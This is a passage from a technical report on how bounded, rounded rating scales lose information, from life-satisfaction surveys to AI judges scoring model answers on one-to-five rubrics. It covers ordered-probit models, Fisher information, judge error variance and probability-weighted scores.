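Kaiser and Lepinteur found the same weakness outside research on wellbeing. When they allowed any increasing recoding, they could reverse 58% of coefficients for trust, 56% for attitudes to risk and 44% for political preferences in 16 papers from the five leading economics journals, compared with 41% for wellbeing in the same journals.

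This evidence answers only part of Bond and Lang's argument. It makes recodings with very unequal steps look implausible for life satisfaction, so it is unreasonable to treat every reversal as equally likely. But mean satisfaction also depends on how far people's satisfaction lies beyond the highest and lowest answers, and neither the sliders nor the continuous answers measure that.

### Scales with more and more answers

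Offering more answer options reduces rounding, and Goff studied what happens as the number of options grows without limit, which he calls the dense response limit. He asked whether we can compare the effects of a gradual change, such as a rise in income, and an all-or-nothing change, such as losing a job.

A small rise in income changes the answers only of people who are close to the boundary between two answers. Losing a job can change a person's answer by several steps. The coefficients on income and job loss therefore weight people differently, and their ratio may not equal the ratio of the effects on happiness.

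Goff bounds this error in the dense response limit. If each person's reporting function is roughly linear, all-or-nothing changes tend to look too large relative to gradual ones, but by a factor of at most two. If the coefficient on an all-or-nothing change is twice the coefficient on a gradual one, the true effect could be anywhere from equal to twice as large. The bounds are usually much narrower if people's ratings are also similarly sensitive to happiness. In Goff's simulations with ordinary numbers of response options, the distortion was serious only when the effects were implausibly large.

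The result depends on people reporting linearly, and offering more answer options doesn't guarantee that they do. Goff distinguishes information lost because there are few options from information lost because the options are unevenly spaced. A slider with a thousand positions removes most of the first loss but none of the second, and it is still bounded at both ends.

### What density and endpoints do for scale types

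Stevens listed types of scale without explaining why these types and not others kept appearing. Measurement theorists later found a partial explanation in the symmetries of the quantities, which depends on density, endpoints and continuity.

An automorphism maps each element of a structure to an element of the same structure, using every element exactly once and preserving all relations among them. Doubling every length is an automorphism of the lengths, because the longer of two lengths is still longer after doubling, and doubling the sum of two lengths gives the sum of the doubled lengths.

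Narens and Luce describe the symmetry of a structure with two numbers. The degree of homogeneity is the largest m such that, for any two increasing sequences of m elements, some automorphism maps the first to the second. The degree of uniqueness is the smallest n such that any two automorphisms that agree on n elements agree everywhere. The pair (m, n) is the scale type.

| Structure | Homogeneity | Uniqueness |
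|---|---|---|
| Lengths, with order and addition | 1 | 1 |
| Temperatures, with order and equality of differences | 2 | 2 |
| All real numbers, with order only | infinite | infinite |
| Real numbers from 0 to 10 inclusive, with order only | 0 | infinite |
| All integers, with order only | 1 | 1 |
| Five marks, with order only | 0 | 0 |

The lengths form a ratio scale, the temperatures an interval scale, and the real numbers with order alone an ordinal scale. Adding endpoints makes a structure non-homogeneous, because every automorphism must map the greatest element to itself. Under Narens and Luce's general test, a structure is not homogeneous if a property defined by its own relations holds for some elements but not for others. On a scale from 0 to 10, "nothing is greater than this" is such a property because it holds only for 10.

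Losing density also matters because an automorphism of the integers' order can shift every number, for example by adding 3, but cannot map two neighbouring integers to two that have another integer between them.

The only automorphism of a finite order is the identity, which leaves everything where it is, because the lowest mark must go to the lowest mark, the next to the next, and so on. We can still replace 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 with any five increasing numbers, though we can't rearrange the marks themselves. For a structure that maps onto the entire real line, each change of numbering corresponds to an automorphism. This correspondence doesn't hold on a five-point scale, so we can't use symmetry to learn how large the steps are.

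Louis Narens and Theodore Alper proved the main theorem, which applies to continua, structures with the same order as the real numbers. If a continuum has a homogeneity of at least 1 and a finite uniqueness, its type can only be (1, 1), (1, 2) or (2, 2), so two fixed values are always enough to determine its scale. Type (1, 2) lies between a ratio and an interval scale. It lets us move the zero freely but change the unit only by powers of a fixed factor, for instance by doubling or halving it.

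The restriction does not apply to the rational numbers. According to Rizza, a theorem that Peter Cameron proved in 1989 leaves open every finite type in which m is smaller than n. Like the reals, the rationals are dense and have no endpoints, but they lack the least-upper-bound property. So the short list of types for continua depends on that property. Rizza warns that a researcher who replaces rational values with real ones for mathematical convenience may rule out scale types that would have fitted the quantity.

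### Scales between ordinal and interval

Larroulet Philippi argues that most real scales give more information than a ranking but less than a scale with equal steps, a possibility the theorem might seem to rule out. The fewer recodings a scale allows, the weaker the condition we need to compare averages validly.

One example is a scale that Larroulet Philippi calls ordinal*, which allows only increasing, concave recodings, so the steps never get larger towards the top. Comparing averages on this scale requires only second-order stochastic dominance, a weaker condition than first-order dominance. The middle group therefore has a higher average than the split group under every permitted recoding, whereas a purely ordinal scale leaves their ranking open.

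We could also be sure of the middle group's lead if we knew that no step on the five-point scale was more than 1.2 times as large as any other, since a reversal requires a ratio above 1.25. A limit of three times would not be enough. But an ordinal scale is not supposed to provide either limit, because it gives only the order of the answers.

Larroulet Philippi supports this by arguing that a higher average rating is usually some evidence of a higher true average, and that the strength of the evidence depends on how equal the steps are. A researcher would have to be certain that the steps are equal to trust the comparison completely. Ignoring it completely, as the textbook rule for ordinal scales requires, makes sense only if the researcher is certain that the steps are so unequal that the averages carry no information, or at least cannot rule out any degree of inequality. Few researchers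 are in either position. Even Friedrich Mohs, whose hardness scale is the standard example of an ordinal scale, thought that its steps were not very different except for the last one, from 9 to 10, and later measurements largely confirmed this.

Rizza agrees that intermediate scales are legitimate but objects to the conclusion that measurement theory is an obstacle to them. The theorem on continua depends on choices that a researcher can reject, such as using real numbers, assuming a continuum, and requiring a high degree of symmetry. Another is requiring the permitted recodings to form a group, meaning that we can undo each one with another permitted recoding. The concave recodings do not form a group, because they include taking the square root of a positive number but not squaring it. According to Rizza, measurement theorists already study such collections.

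Rizza also thinks that appealing to researchers' beliefs is too easy without mathematics, because beliefs about a scale can contradict one another. Someone who wants smooth functions, real numbers and a particular kind of symmetry may find that no structure has all three. This warning is fair, but it is less of a refutation than it sounds, because Larroulet Philippi's target was the textbook rule that every scale is either ordinal or interval, and the paper explicitly leaves open whether measurement theory itself is at fault. Kaiser and Lepinteur's work shows one way to satisfy both sides. The recodings with a cost of up to 0.20 form a precisely defined set between ordinal and interval, and that limit comes from data on how people use the scale.

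### Michell's demand for evidence

The psychologist Joel Michell raises the earlier question of whether the attribute has the structure of a quantity at all. *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* (Michell, 1997) lists five conditions for a continuous quantity. Three concern addition. Any two different amounts must differ by a third amount, and neither the order nor the grouping in which we combine amounts may affect the total. The fourth condition is density, which requires another amount between any two different amounts. The fifth is continuity, which requires every non-empty set of amounts with an upper bound to have a least upper bound.

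Michell's central claim is that these conditions form an empirical hypothesis, which could be false. Researchers should first test whether the attribute is quantitative (the scientific task) and then build a procedure to measure it (the instrumental task). He thinks that psychologists skipped the scientific task and that Stevens made this respectable by defining measurement as the assignment of numerals according to a rule. Of the 44 psychology books Michell examined, 39 used a definition of that form. A life-satisfaction survey that assigns a number from 0 to 10 meets this definition whether or not satisfaction is quantitative.

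Some of the conditions are testable. With rigid rods, we can check that joining two end to end gives the same total length in either order. For sensations, Michell describes a test based on differences, which we can adapt to life satisfaction. Suppose people judge the step from 5 to 6 to be equal to the step from 7 to 8, and the step from 6 to 7 to be equal to the step from 8 to 9. If differences in satisfaction add up, they should also judge the distance from 5 to 7 to be equal to the distance from 7 to 9. If they don't, that would count against the hypothesis.

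Kaiser and Lepinteur's slider task can't reveal such a failure. Distances along a line always add up, so anyone who makes the two pairs of small steps equal on the screen also makes the two larger distances equal. If satisfaction is a quantity, the task measures how unequal the steps are, but it doesn't test that assumption.

Density and continuity are harder to test than addition. Michell accepts that some of the conditions, including continuity, can never be tested separately and directly, and no finite set of comparisons can refute density. Evidence for them has to come from a theory that includes them and makes predictions that could fail, as happened with temperature. Letting people answer 6.4 instead of 6 on a slider does not provide this evidence, because they could use the slider the same way even if their satisfaction had only a few distinct levels.

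## How much of a continuous quantity a five-point score retains

In an invented case, we can calculate exactly what a survey loses beyond its top answer because we choose the true values, which we can't do in a real survey. Suppose three AI systems have latent qualities of 4, 6 and 8 on an unbounded scale, and a grader rates their work from 1 to 5. The grader rounds each quality to the nearest whole number, but gives a 1 to everything below 1.5 and a 5 to everything above 4.5. The boundaries between scores, called thresholds, are therefore 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5.

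If every piece of a system's work is exactly as good as its latent quality, the system at 4 always gets a 4, while the systems at 6 and 8 always get a 5, so they stay tied however many ratings they receive.

Real work varies, so now suppose that the quality of each piece is the system's latent quality μ plus normally distributed noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each threshold that the work passes adds a point, so

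mean rating = 1 + Φ(μ − 1.5) + Φ(μ − 2.5) + Φ(μ − 3.5) + Φ(μ − 4.5),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z.

| True quality | Share of ratings that are 5 | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30.9% | 3.93 |
| 6 | 93.3% | 4.93 |
| 8 | 99.98% | 4.9998 |

Going from 4 to 6 raises the mean rating by 1.00, but going from 6 to 8 raises it by only 0.07. Anyone who treated the means as an interval scale would think the second improvement was about a fourteenth the size of the first.

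The noise does make the systems at 6 and 8 distinguishable, however. After 44 ratings, the system at 6 has a 95% chance of having received at least one rating below 5, while the system at 8 has a chance of about 1%. Distinguishing 8 from 10 takes far more ratings, because the system at 8 would need about 12,900 to have a 95% chance of receiving at least one below 5.

### Why noise can help

Noise also lets averages recover differences smaller than one step. Systems at 3.8 and 4.2 would both get a 4 every time without noise. With it, their mean ratings are 3.75 and 4.09, and after 100 ratings each, the difference is about 2.6 times its standard error. The system at 4.2 is closer to the threshold at 4.5, so its work crosses it more often, and how often it does shows how close the system is.

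Engineers sometimes add noise for this purpose when they digitise signals, a technique called dithering. *Information and Statistical Efficiency When Quantizing Noisy DC Values* (Moschitta, Schoukens and Carbone, 2018) analyses repeated measurements of a constant voltage by an instrument that rounds but never clips. Without noise, the readings carry no information about where the voltage lies between two thresholds. With noise of a third of a step, they keep about half of the information in the worst case, and with noise of a full step, nearly all of it. The average reading is biased towards the permitted values, but the bias shrinks quickly as the noise grows. By the paper's formula, it is at most 0.054 of a step when the noise is 0.3 of a step, and 0.002 when the noise is half a step.

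Dithering works only if the noise differs from one rating to the next. Having a grader mark the same work again adds no information if the grader always gives it the same mark, as an AI judge may.

It also needs a threshold close enough for the noise to cross. The system at 4 has thresholds on both sides, and its work crosses them often. The system at 8 has none above it, and the nearest one below, at 4.5, is 3.5 standard deviations away. We would learn more from its ratings if its work varied more. With a noise standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, its work would fall below 4.5 in 4% of cases instead of 0.02%. An engineer can add that noise to a voltage, but someone evaluating an AI system would do better to set harder tasks.

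### Fisher information

Fisher information measures how much one observation narrows down an unknown value. If each observation carries information I, the best unbiased estimate from n independent observations has a variance of about 1/(nI) when n is large. An unrounded, unclipped measurement with noise of standard deviation σ carries I = 1/σ², which gives the usual variance of an average, σ²/n.

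In *Scattering Measures and Information Geometry*, Oda (2026) shows for physics experiments that processing the data by a rule that doesn't depend on the unknown value cannot increase this information. Clipping and rounding are rules of that kind, so they can only preserve or reduce it.

For results that fall into categories, Cabral Farias and Brossier (2013), in *Optimal Scalar Quantization for Parameter Estimation*, use a definition that comes to

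I = Σ (Pₖ′)² / Pₖ,

where Pₖ is the probability of category k and Pₖ′ is the rate at which that probability changes as the unknown value rises. A test with a single threshold has two categories. A pass has probability p and a fail has probability 1 − p, so the rates of change are p′ and −p′, and

I = p′²/p + p′²/(1 − p) = p′² / (p(1 − p)).

The numerator is large when a small change in quality changes the pass rate a lot. The denominator is the variance of a single result.

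If the true quality lies d standard deviations above the threshold, then p = Φ(d) and p′ = φ(d)/σ, where φ(d) = e^(−d²/2)/√(2π) is the height of the normal curve. Dividing by the 1/σ² of an exact measurement gives

share retained = φ(d)² / (Φ(d) × (1 − Φ(d))).

At the threshold, this is (1/2π)/(1/4) = 2/π, or about 0.64. *Asymptotic Parameter Tracking Performance with Measurement Data of 1-bit Resolution* (2014) has the same formula for radio receivers that record only whether a signal is positive or negative.

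| Distance from the threshold, in standard deviations | Pass rate | Share of information retained | Pass-or-fail trials equal to 100 exact measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.64 | 157 |
| 1 | 84% | 0.44 | 228 |
| 2 | 97.7% | 0.13 | 763 |
| 3 | 99.87% | 0.015 | about 6,900 |
| 4 | 99.997% | 0.0006 | about 177,000 |

When the quantity's mean is near the threshold, a pass-or-fail score loses only about a third of the information in an exact measurement, and 57 extra trials for every 100 make up for the loss. The evaluator needs almost 70 times as many trials as with exact measurements when the mean is three standard deviations from the threshold.

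The last two rows are optimistic for small samples, because they assume enough trials to produce some failures. Without failures, the data give only a lower limit on quality. A hundred 5s in a row on the grader's scale show with 95% confidence that a system's quality is at least 6.4, and a thousand raise that limit to 7.2.

### Separating the cost of rounding from the cost of clipping

The same formula gives how much information a single rating retains about each of the three systems. The next table compares rounding to whole numbers without clipping, clipping between 1 and 5 without rounding, and the grader's actual scale, which does both.

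| True quality | Rounded only | Clipped only | Clipped and rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 92% | 97% | 86% |
| 6 | 92% | 47% | 27% |
| 8 | 92% | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Rounding loses about 8% of the information whatever the system's true quality, because there is always a threshold within half a step. Clipping loses almost nothing when the true quality is 4 and nearly everything when it is 8. Doing both loses even more, because work worth 4.8 then gets a 5, the same score as work worth 12.

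Clipped scores can still look very precise. After 100 ratings, the standard error of the mean rating is about 0.09 for the system with quality 4 and 0.002 for the system with quality 8, because nearly all of the better system's ratings are 5. The evaluator then has a very precise mean rating for the better system but still knows very little about its quality.

This matters for tools that decide when an evaluation has run long enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes one such tool, optstop, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Optstop can handle rubric scores from 0 to 10 and stops an evaluation once the estimate of the score is precise or stable enough. In a validation with about 200 items and ten attempts at each, it would have cut the number of attempts by 57% to 97% with little change in the scores. The reduction was larger when scores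 were close to the floor or the ceiling, because scores vary less there. Stopping sooner in those cases is sensible if the aim is to estimate the score, but a narrow interval near the ceiling is no reason to stop if the aim is to find out how capable a model is. The tool samples more cautiously when measured performance falls below 1%, where a rare success could reveal a dangerous ability, but it has no matching safeguard near the ceiling.

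### How few categories are enough

In 1957 the statistician David Cox studied how much information remains when we sort normally distributed values into a few groups. Hung and Kshirsagar (1984) later took up his result in *A note on optimum grouping and the relative discriminating power*. Replacing every value with the average of its group keeps the differences between groups but removes those within them. Eubank (1982), in *Optimal Grouping, Spacing, Stratification and Piecewise Constant Approximation*, showed that Cox's problem amounts to choosing the boundaries that leave the least variance within groups. For normal noise, grouping preserves the same share of the variance as of the Fisher information about the mean, so the same figures apply to both.

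Wu, Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal binning of continuous traits*, calculated these figures for dairy cattle, whose body traits breeders often score from 1 to 9. They spaced the inner thresholds equally and compared putting the outermost ones at the best position with the common practice of putting them three standard deviations from the mean. The figure for two categories comes from Cabral Farias and Brossier.

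| Categories | Best-placed thresholds | Outermost thresholds at ±3 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | – |
| 3 | 81% | 3% |
| 4 | 88% | 65% |
| 5 | 92% | 75% |
| 6 | 94% | 84% |

Five well-placed categories lose only 8%. Wu and colleagues needed seven categories to keep 95% and about twenty to keep 99%. Placement matters much more when there are few categories. With three categories and thresholds at ±3, about 99.7% of the cattle get the middle score, so the score barely distinguishes them. Two categories with a boundary in the middle retain over twenty times as much. The exact spacing between thresholds matters less. Cabral Farias and Brossier found that, for normal noise, unequal spacing was only negligibly better than equal spacing.

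With five categories, the best thresholds lie about 0.4 and 1.2 standard deviations on either side of the mean and retain 92%. The grader's scale retains 86% for the system at 4, because three of its thresholds lie below 4 and only one lies above.

### What goes wrong when ratings become plain numbers

When we know the noise, we can work out its effects, but most researchers simply average the ratings. Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, looked at all the articles in three psychology journals that mentioned "Likert" and found that every one that analysed ordinal data treated the ratings as plain numbers. They then showed by simulation that this can produce false alarms (finding a difference where there is none), misses (failing to find a real one) and inversions (putting two groups in the wrong order).

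The grader's scale can produce all three errors if some systems are more erratic than others.

| System | True quality | Standard deviation of the noise | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady 5 | 5 | 1 | 4.62 |
| Erratic 5 | 5 | 2 | 4.23 |
| Erratic 5.5 | 5.5 | 2 | 4.44 |
| Erratic 6 | 6 | 2 | 4.62 |

Steady 5 and Erratic 5 are equally good on average, but their mean ratings differ by 0.39, so comparing them gives a false alarm. Comparing Steady 5 with Erratic 6 gives a miss, because their mean ratings agree to two decimals even though their average quality differs. Comparing Steady 5 with Erratic 5.5 gives an inversion, because the one that is better on average gets the lower mean rating. More data would only make the false alarm and the inversion look more certain.

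The ceiling causes these errors. An erratic system's best work can't score above 5, but its worst work still lowers the average by the full amount. If the grader rounded without clipping, all four mean ratings would almost exactly equal the true qualities. The recoding reversals in research on life satisfaction depend on the step sizes being unknown, whereas here the order reverses even though the steps are known and equal.

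According to Liddell and Kruschke, averaging several items doesn't help, and treating the ratings as numbers gives no reliable way to detect the error. How much the error matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Erratic 6 is better on average than Steady 5, but it produces work below 2.5 about 4% of the time, compared with 0.6% for Steady 5. A hospital might reasonably choose Steady 5, but it should base that choice on the low ratings rather than on the average ratings happening to agree.

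### The ordered-probit model

Liddell and Kruschke recommend the ordered-probit model instead. It assumes that each rating comes from a continuous, normally distributed value that thresholds have cut into categories. With thresholds τ₁ to τ₄, and with τ₀ = −∞ and τ₅ = +∞,

P(rating = k) = Φ((τₖ − μ)/σ) − Φ((τₖ₋₁ − μ)/σ).

We have been using this model to get from quality to ratings. A statistician starts with the observed ratings and looks for the values of μ and σ that make the model fit them best.

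For Erratic 6, 22.7% of ratings are below 5 and 10.6% are below 4. In a normal distribution, 22.7% of values lie more than 0.75 standard deviations below the mean, and 10.6% lie more than 1.25 below it. The rounding thresholds at 4.5 and 3.5 must therefore be 0.75 and 1.25 standard deviations below the mean. These thresholds are one point apart and half a standard deviation apart, so σ = 2. The mean is 4.5 + 0.75 × 2 = 6, which is correct. This calculation depends on how the ratings below 5 are distributed, which is lost when the ratings are averaged.

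In practice the thresholds are often unknown, and the model has to estimate them too. The ratings then can't determine the zero and unit of the latent scale, so the researcher chooses them, for instance by setting the standard deviation of one group to 1. In *Ordinal Regression Models in Psychology*, Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) use the example of 829 Americans asked whether the government should fund stem-cell research. For people with moderate religious beliefs, the thresholds between the four answers were estimated at −1.25, −0.64 and 0.57 standard deviations. "Probably fund" therefore covers a range twice as wide as "probably not fund", though coding the answers as 1 to 4 would treat the steps as equal. People with liberal beliefs were 0.31 standard deviations more favourable than moderates, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.50.

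The corresponding method for scores that are clipped but not rounded is the Tobit model. It treats a score at the limit as "this much or more", which corrects the estimated mean if the noise is normal, but it doesn't show how far beyond the limit any particular case lies.

### When the model's assumptions are wrong

The ordered-probit model estimates distances from ordered categories by assuming a shape for the noise. Item-response models for benchmarks require the same choice of curve. Suppose the noise is normal, and an analyst knows the top threshold and the standard deviation but assumes a logistic curve, which has somewhat thicker tails. From the true share of 5s, the analyst would estimate the quality of a system at 6 as 5.95 and that of a system at 8 as 9.1. The two curves nearly agree close to a threshold, but far from it the estimate depends mostly on which one the analyst assumes.

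Rare accidents cause larger errors. If the system with quality 8 crashes in 1% of its attempts, for reasons unrelated to its quality, and gets a low mark each time, only about 99% of its ratings are 5. An analyst who uses that share and assumes normal noise will estimate its quality at 6.8. A system with quality 20 and the same crash rate would get the same estimate.

The model also assumes that the thresholds are the same for everyone. Ratings depend only on the distance between quality and threshold, so a grader who lowers every threshold by half a point for one system makes it look half a point better, and this can't be detected from the ratings. Some other departures from this assumption can be detected. When Bürkner and Vuorre fitted a different model that allowed religious belief to have a separate effect at each step between answers, liberals differed clearly from moderates only in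 preferring "definitely fund" to "probably fund", a pattern that a single shift of 0.31 along the latent scale doesn't describe very well.

A fitted model can still be useful when its assumed thresholds are slightly wrong. Moschitta and colleagues simulated an instrument whose thresholds were up to a third of a step out of place, then analysed its readings as if the thresholds were correct. When the noise was small compared with the steps, a fitted model still usually estimated the voltage better than the plain average did. It had little advantage when the displacements were much larger. *Performance Analysis for Pilot-based 1-bit Channel Estimation with Unknown Quantization Threshold* (2016) found that a radio receiver loses the most precision from not knowing the threshold when the threshold is far from the centre of the signal. An evaluator's results therefore depend most on a model's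 assumptions in the cases where the model is most needed.

### Moving the thresholds

Collecting different ratings is better. The next table gives the share of information that one rating retains under four versions of the scale, again with noise of standard deviation 1.

| Scale | Quality 4 | Quality 6 | Quality 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5, whole marks | 86% | 27% | 0.3% |
| 1 to 5, with half marks | 93% | 37% | 0.7% |
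| Five marks, thresholds from 5.5 to 8.5 | 27% | 86% | 86% |
| 1 to 10, whole marks | 92% | 92% | 92% |

Allowing half marks nearly doubles the number of categories, from five to nine, but adds little information about the system at 8. That gain comes mainly from moving the highest threshold from 4.5 to 4.75. Raising all four thresholds by four points adds no categories and retains over 250 times as much information about that system, but it loses information about the system at 4, which is now close to the floor. Rounding therefore loses little information as long as the thresholds surround the quantity, while clipping loses a lot when the quantity is well beyond the last threshold.

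The best position for the thresholds depends on the unknown quality that the evaluator is trying to estimate. Cabral Farias and Brossier therefore start with a guess, estimate the value from the first results, move the thresholds to the new estimate and repeat. In their simulations with 16 or 32 categories, the procedure came close to the best precision that their theory allows after starting from a wrong guess.

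A grader moves a threshold by changing what a piece of work must do to earn a mark. In this report's opening example, where one program only met its description and another ran a hundred times faster, the grader could reserve the top mark for programs that also meet a speed limit. If the grader is given a scale from 1 to 10 but only doubles the old marks, the systems at 6 and 8 will both still get a 10 nearly every time.

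## AI judges that grade answers from one to five

Many language model tasks, such as summarising an article or advising a customer, have no single correct answer, so developers often use a second language model as a judge. The judge reads the question, the answer and a rubric describing a good answer, then returns a whole number, typically from 1 to 5. A leaderboard then ranks the tested models by their average score.

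*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) used this procedure to grade news summaries. For coherence, the judge received a definition and a scale from 1 to 5, and wrote its own list of steps, such as checking whether the summary covered the article's main points in a logical order. It then read the article and the summary and filled in a form with the score. Liu and colleagues noticed that summaries tied because one score, such as 3, was usually the most common by far, and because the judges mostly returned whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals.

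A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose a judge gives "4" a probability of 55% and "5" a probability of 45%. Software that keeps only the most likely token records a 4, just as it would if the judge had given "4" a probability of 99%. This rounding loses information in addition to what is lost by clipping scores at 5.

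### One rubric point or several hundred rating points

*Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows how crowded the top of a five-point scale can become. The researchers gave 15 language models 988 cases from six fields, including biomedicine, finance and accident investigation. Each case contained facts but not the conclusion that experts had reached, and the models had to propose hypotheses worth testing. Another model scored each answer from 1 to 5 on up to six criteria. It also compared answers in pairs, choosing one of five verdicts from "significantly better" to "significantly worse". It judged each pair in both orders, because judges may favour the answer in a particular position.

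Within each field, the models' rubric scores lay within one point of each other, while their ratings from paired comparisons spanned a range 345 to 490 points wide. In the three scientific fields, 95% to 98% of rubric assessments were 4.0 or higher. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a judge without a correct answer to refer to can more easily choose between two answers than give a low score.

They describe the contrast as compression by a factor of 430 to 725. That factor doesn't measure lost information, because the size of a rating point is arbitrary. Multiplying every rating by ten would change the factor tenfold without separating any two models better.

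The changes in rank are better evidence. Kendall's correlation is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It ranged from 0.52 to 0.82 between the rubric and comparison rankings, so, leaving ties aside, the two methods disagreed about 9% to 24% of pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 was in the top two for finance, IT operations and social science when the judge compared answers, but in none of the three when the judge used the rubric.

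Human experts also judged 1,500 pairs. Their overall ranking agreed closely with the AI judge's (Kendall correlation 0.90), although the correlation was only 0.53 in biomedicine. This agreement supports the AI judge's comparisons, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the experts had given scores, because they compared pairs too.

### How large a difference a judge can detect

The error in the scores determines whether a fraction of a rubric point means anything. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured this error with about 350,000 scores from 0 to 5. Nine judges each scored every answer three times. The answers came from 42 systems (14 models with three prompts each) responding to four sets of questions, three of them from the public benchmarks MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

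For q questions, j judges and r repeated runs, the error variance of a system's average score is

V = Q/q + J/j + M/(qj) + E/(qjr).

Here Q is the variance from systems doing better on some questions than others, J comes from judges favouring particular systems, M from judges reacting differently to particular answers, and E from a judge changing its score between runs. The smallest detectable difference between two systems is 1.96 × √(2V). The term J/j doesn't contain q, so asking more questions can't reduce it.

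With 30 questions, one judge and one run, the smallest detectable difference was between 0.58 and 1.24 points, depending on the question set. A true difference of that size would reach statistical significance only about half the time. Resampling the questions to estimate the error gives error bars of 0.34 to 0.49 points, which are too small by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8 because they leave out error from the judge.

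Anand also found 60 improvements in published papers that could be converted to the same scale. Their median was 0.28 points. All 17 improvements measured on MT-Bench were below that benchmark's smallest detectable difference, which is 0.54 points even with its full 80 questions.

Anand also reports that a single judge would put two neighbouring systems in the true top ten in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time, which is close to chance. Such neighbours differ by only about 0.01 points, so their order hardly matters. The published improvements are more worrying, because researchers draw conclusions from them.

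These figures include an outdated judge and a deliberately weak one. The six current judges agreed with each other more. An evaluator would need five judges from the current group to reach a reliability of 0.8 on MT-Bench, compared with 25 from the full panel. A reliability of 0.8 means that 80% of the variance in average scores reflects consistent differences between systems.

### How much of the error comes from rounding

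We can use Anand's published variances to calculate where the error on MT-Bench comes from, again for 30 questions, one judge from the full panel and one run.

| Source of error | Share of error variance | Do more questions reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| The judge favours particular systems | about 57% | No |
| Systems do better on some questions than on others | about 18% | Yes |
| The judge reacts differently to particular answers | about 17% | Yes |
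| The judge's scores change between runs | about 8% | Yes |

Rounding has no separate row because it affects individual scores and so contributes to the last three rows. If the judges give whole marks and the rounding errors are spread evenly between −0.5 and +0.5, each error has a variance of 1/12. Over 30 questions, rounding accounts for about 5% of the total error variance. Removing it would lower the smallest detectable difference only from 0.63 to about 0.61 points.

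This estimate is too low when nearly every answer gets the same mark, such as a 4, because the rounding errors no longer cancel out and the average barely moves. The estimate also leaves out clipping, which shrinks the differences between strong systems instead of adding error.

Rounding matters more when we compare single answers. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested judges that scored answers separately and also compared them in pairs. When Llama-3.1-70B used a five-point scale, its scores contradicted its comparisons for 23.3% of pairs, including pairs where it gave equal scores but preferred one answer. Using a 100-point scale and averaging over the judge's probabilities reduced this to 14.9%. Finer scores therefore removed about a third of the contradictions, and most of the rest probably have other causes.

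### Finer scales

The simplest remedy is to give the judge a scale with more points. In *Likert or Not*, Godfrey, Nie and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to rate how relevant documents were to a search query, using scales with 2 to 11 points, and then sorted the documents by rating. They also had it rank lists of documents directly. The table shows each method's average NDCG@10 across the ten public datasets they used. NDCG@10 measures, from 0 to 1, how well a method places the most relevant documents in the top ten.

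| Method | Average NDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| 2 marks | 0.527 |
| 3 marks | 0.558 |
| 5 marks | 0.568 |
| 7 marks | 0.574 |
| 11 marks | 0.571 |
| Direct ranking | 0.585 |

Adding a third mark produces most of the gain, and adding marks beyond seven produces none. This fits the earlier finding that five well-placed categories lose little information.

With 11 marks, direct ranking was significantly better than scoring in only 9 of 40 combinations of model and public dataset. On two new datasets about tax and accounting, it beat scoring in nearly every test, though often by a small margin. Godfrey and colleagues built those datasets because the models may have seen the public ones in training, which could hide a difference between the methods.

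Adding marks to the scale helps only if the judge uses them. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared a 9-mark scale with a 99-mark scale, taking the judge's most likely mark each time. Moving to the 99-mark scale cut ties from 35% to 24% of pairs with Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, but raised them from 17% to 20% with GPT-4o.

Changing the whole scoring procedure can have a larger effect. Anand replaced a general rubric with MT-Bench's own prompt, its scale from 1 to 10 and its reference answers for some questions. The number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 fell from 18 to 3. Because Anand made all three changes together, the longer scale may account for little of the improvement.

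### Averaging over the judge's probabilities

Liu and colleagues proposed using the probabilities that the software normally throws away. If p(s) is the judge's probability for mark s, then

score = Σ s × p(s).

The judge that gives 55% to a 4 and 45% to a 5 now produces a score of 4.45, while one that gives 99% to a 4 and 1% to a 5 produces 4.01. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a study of harmful model behaviour, uses the same method on a scale from 0 to 100, so a judge that gives 60% to "30" and 40% to "40" produces a score of 34.

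The first results were mixed. Liu and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the scores with human ratings of summaries. Using the probabilities raised the average correlation from 0.346 to 0.401 with GPT-3.5 as the judge, but only from 0.502 to 0.514 with GPT-4. Kendall's correlation for GPT-4 fell from 0.446 to 0.418. They attribute this fall to how Kendall's measure treats the many ties between whole-number scores.

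Wang, Zhang and Choi's later tests favour the method more clearly. In 92 of 120 comparisons, the average over the probabilities picked the answer that humans preferred more often than the most likely mark did. When GPT-4o scored answers from 1 to 9 without writing out its reasoning, using the average raised accuracy on the RewardBench dataset from 84.0% to 88.0%, with ties counted as half correct. Nearly all of this gain came from breaking ties. The most likely marks tied for 17% of pairs, and the average was right for 72% of those instead of the 50% credited to a tie, which adds 0.17 × 0.22, or 3.7 percentage points.

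The method works only if the judge spreads its probability over several marks, much as dithering works only if there is noise. Asking GPT-4o to explain its judgement first cut the standard deviation of that distribution from about 10% of the scale to 4%. With so little spread, the average gives little information beyond the most likely mark. The method also can't undo clipping, since two answers still tie if the judge puts all its probability on 5 for both.

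### Paired comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

A comparison has no highest mark, since a judge can always prefer one excellent answer to another. To turn comparisons into ratings, researchers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system an ability θ and assumes that

P(A beats B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B),

where σ is the logistic function.

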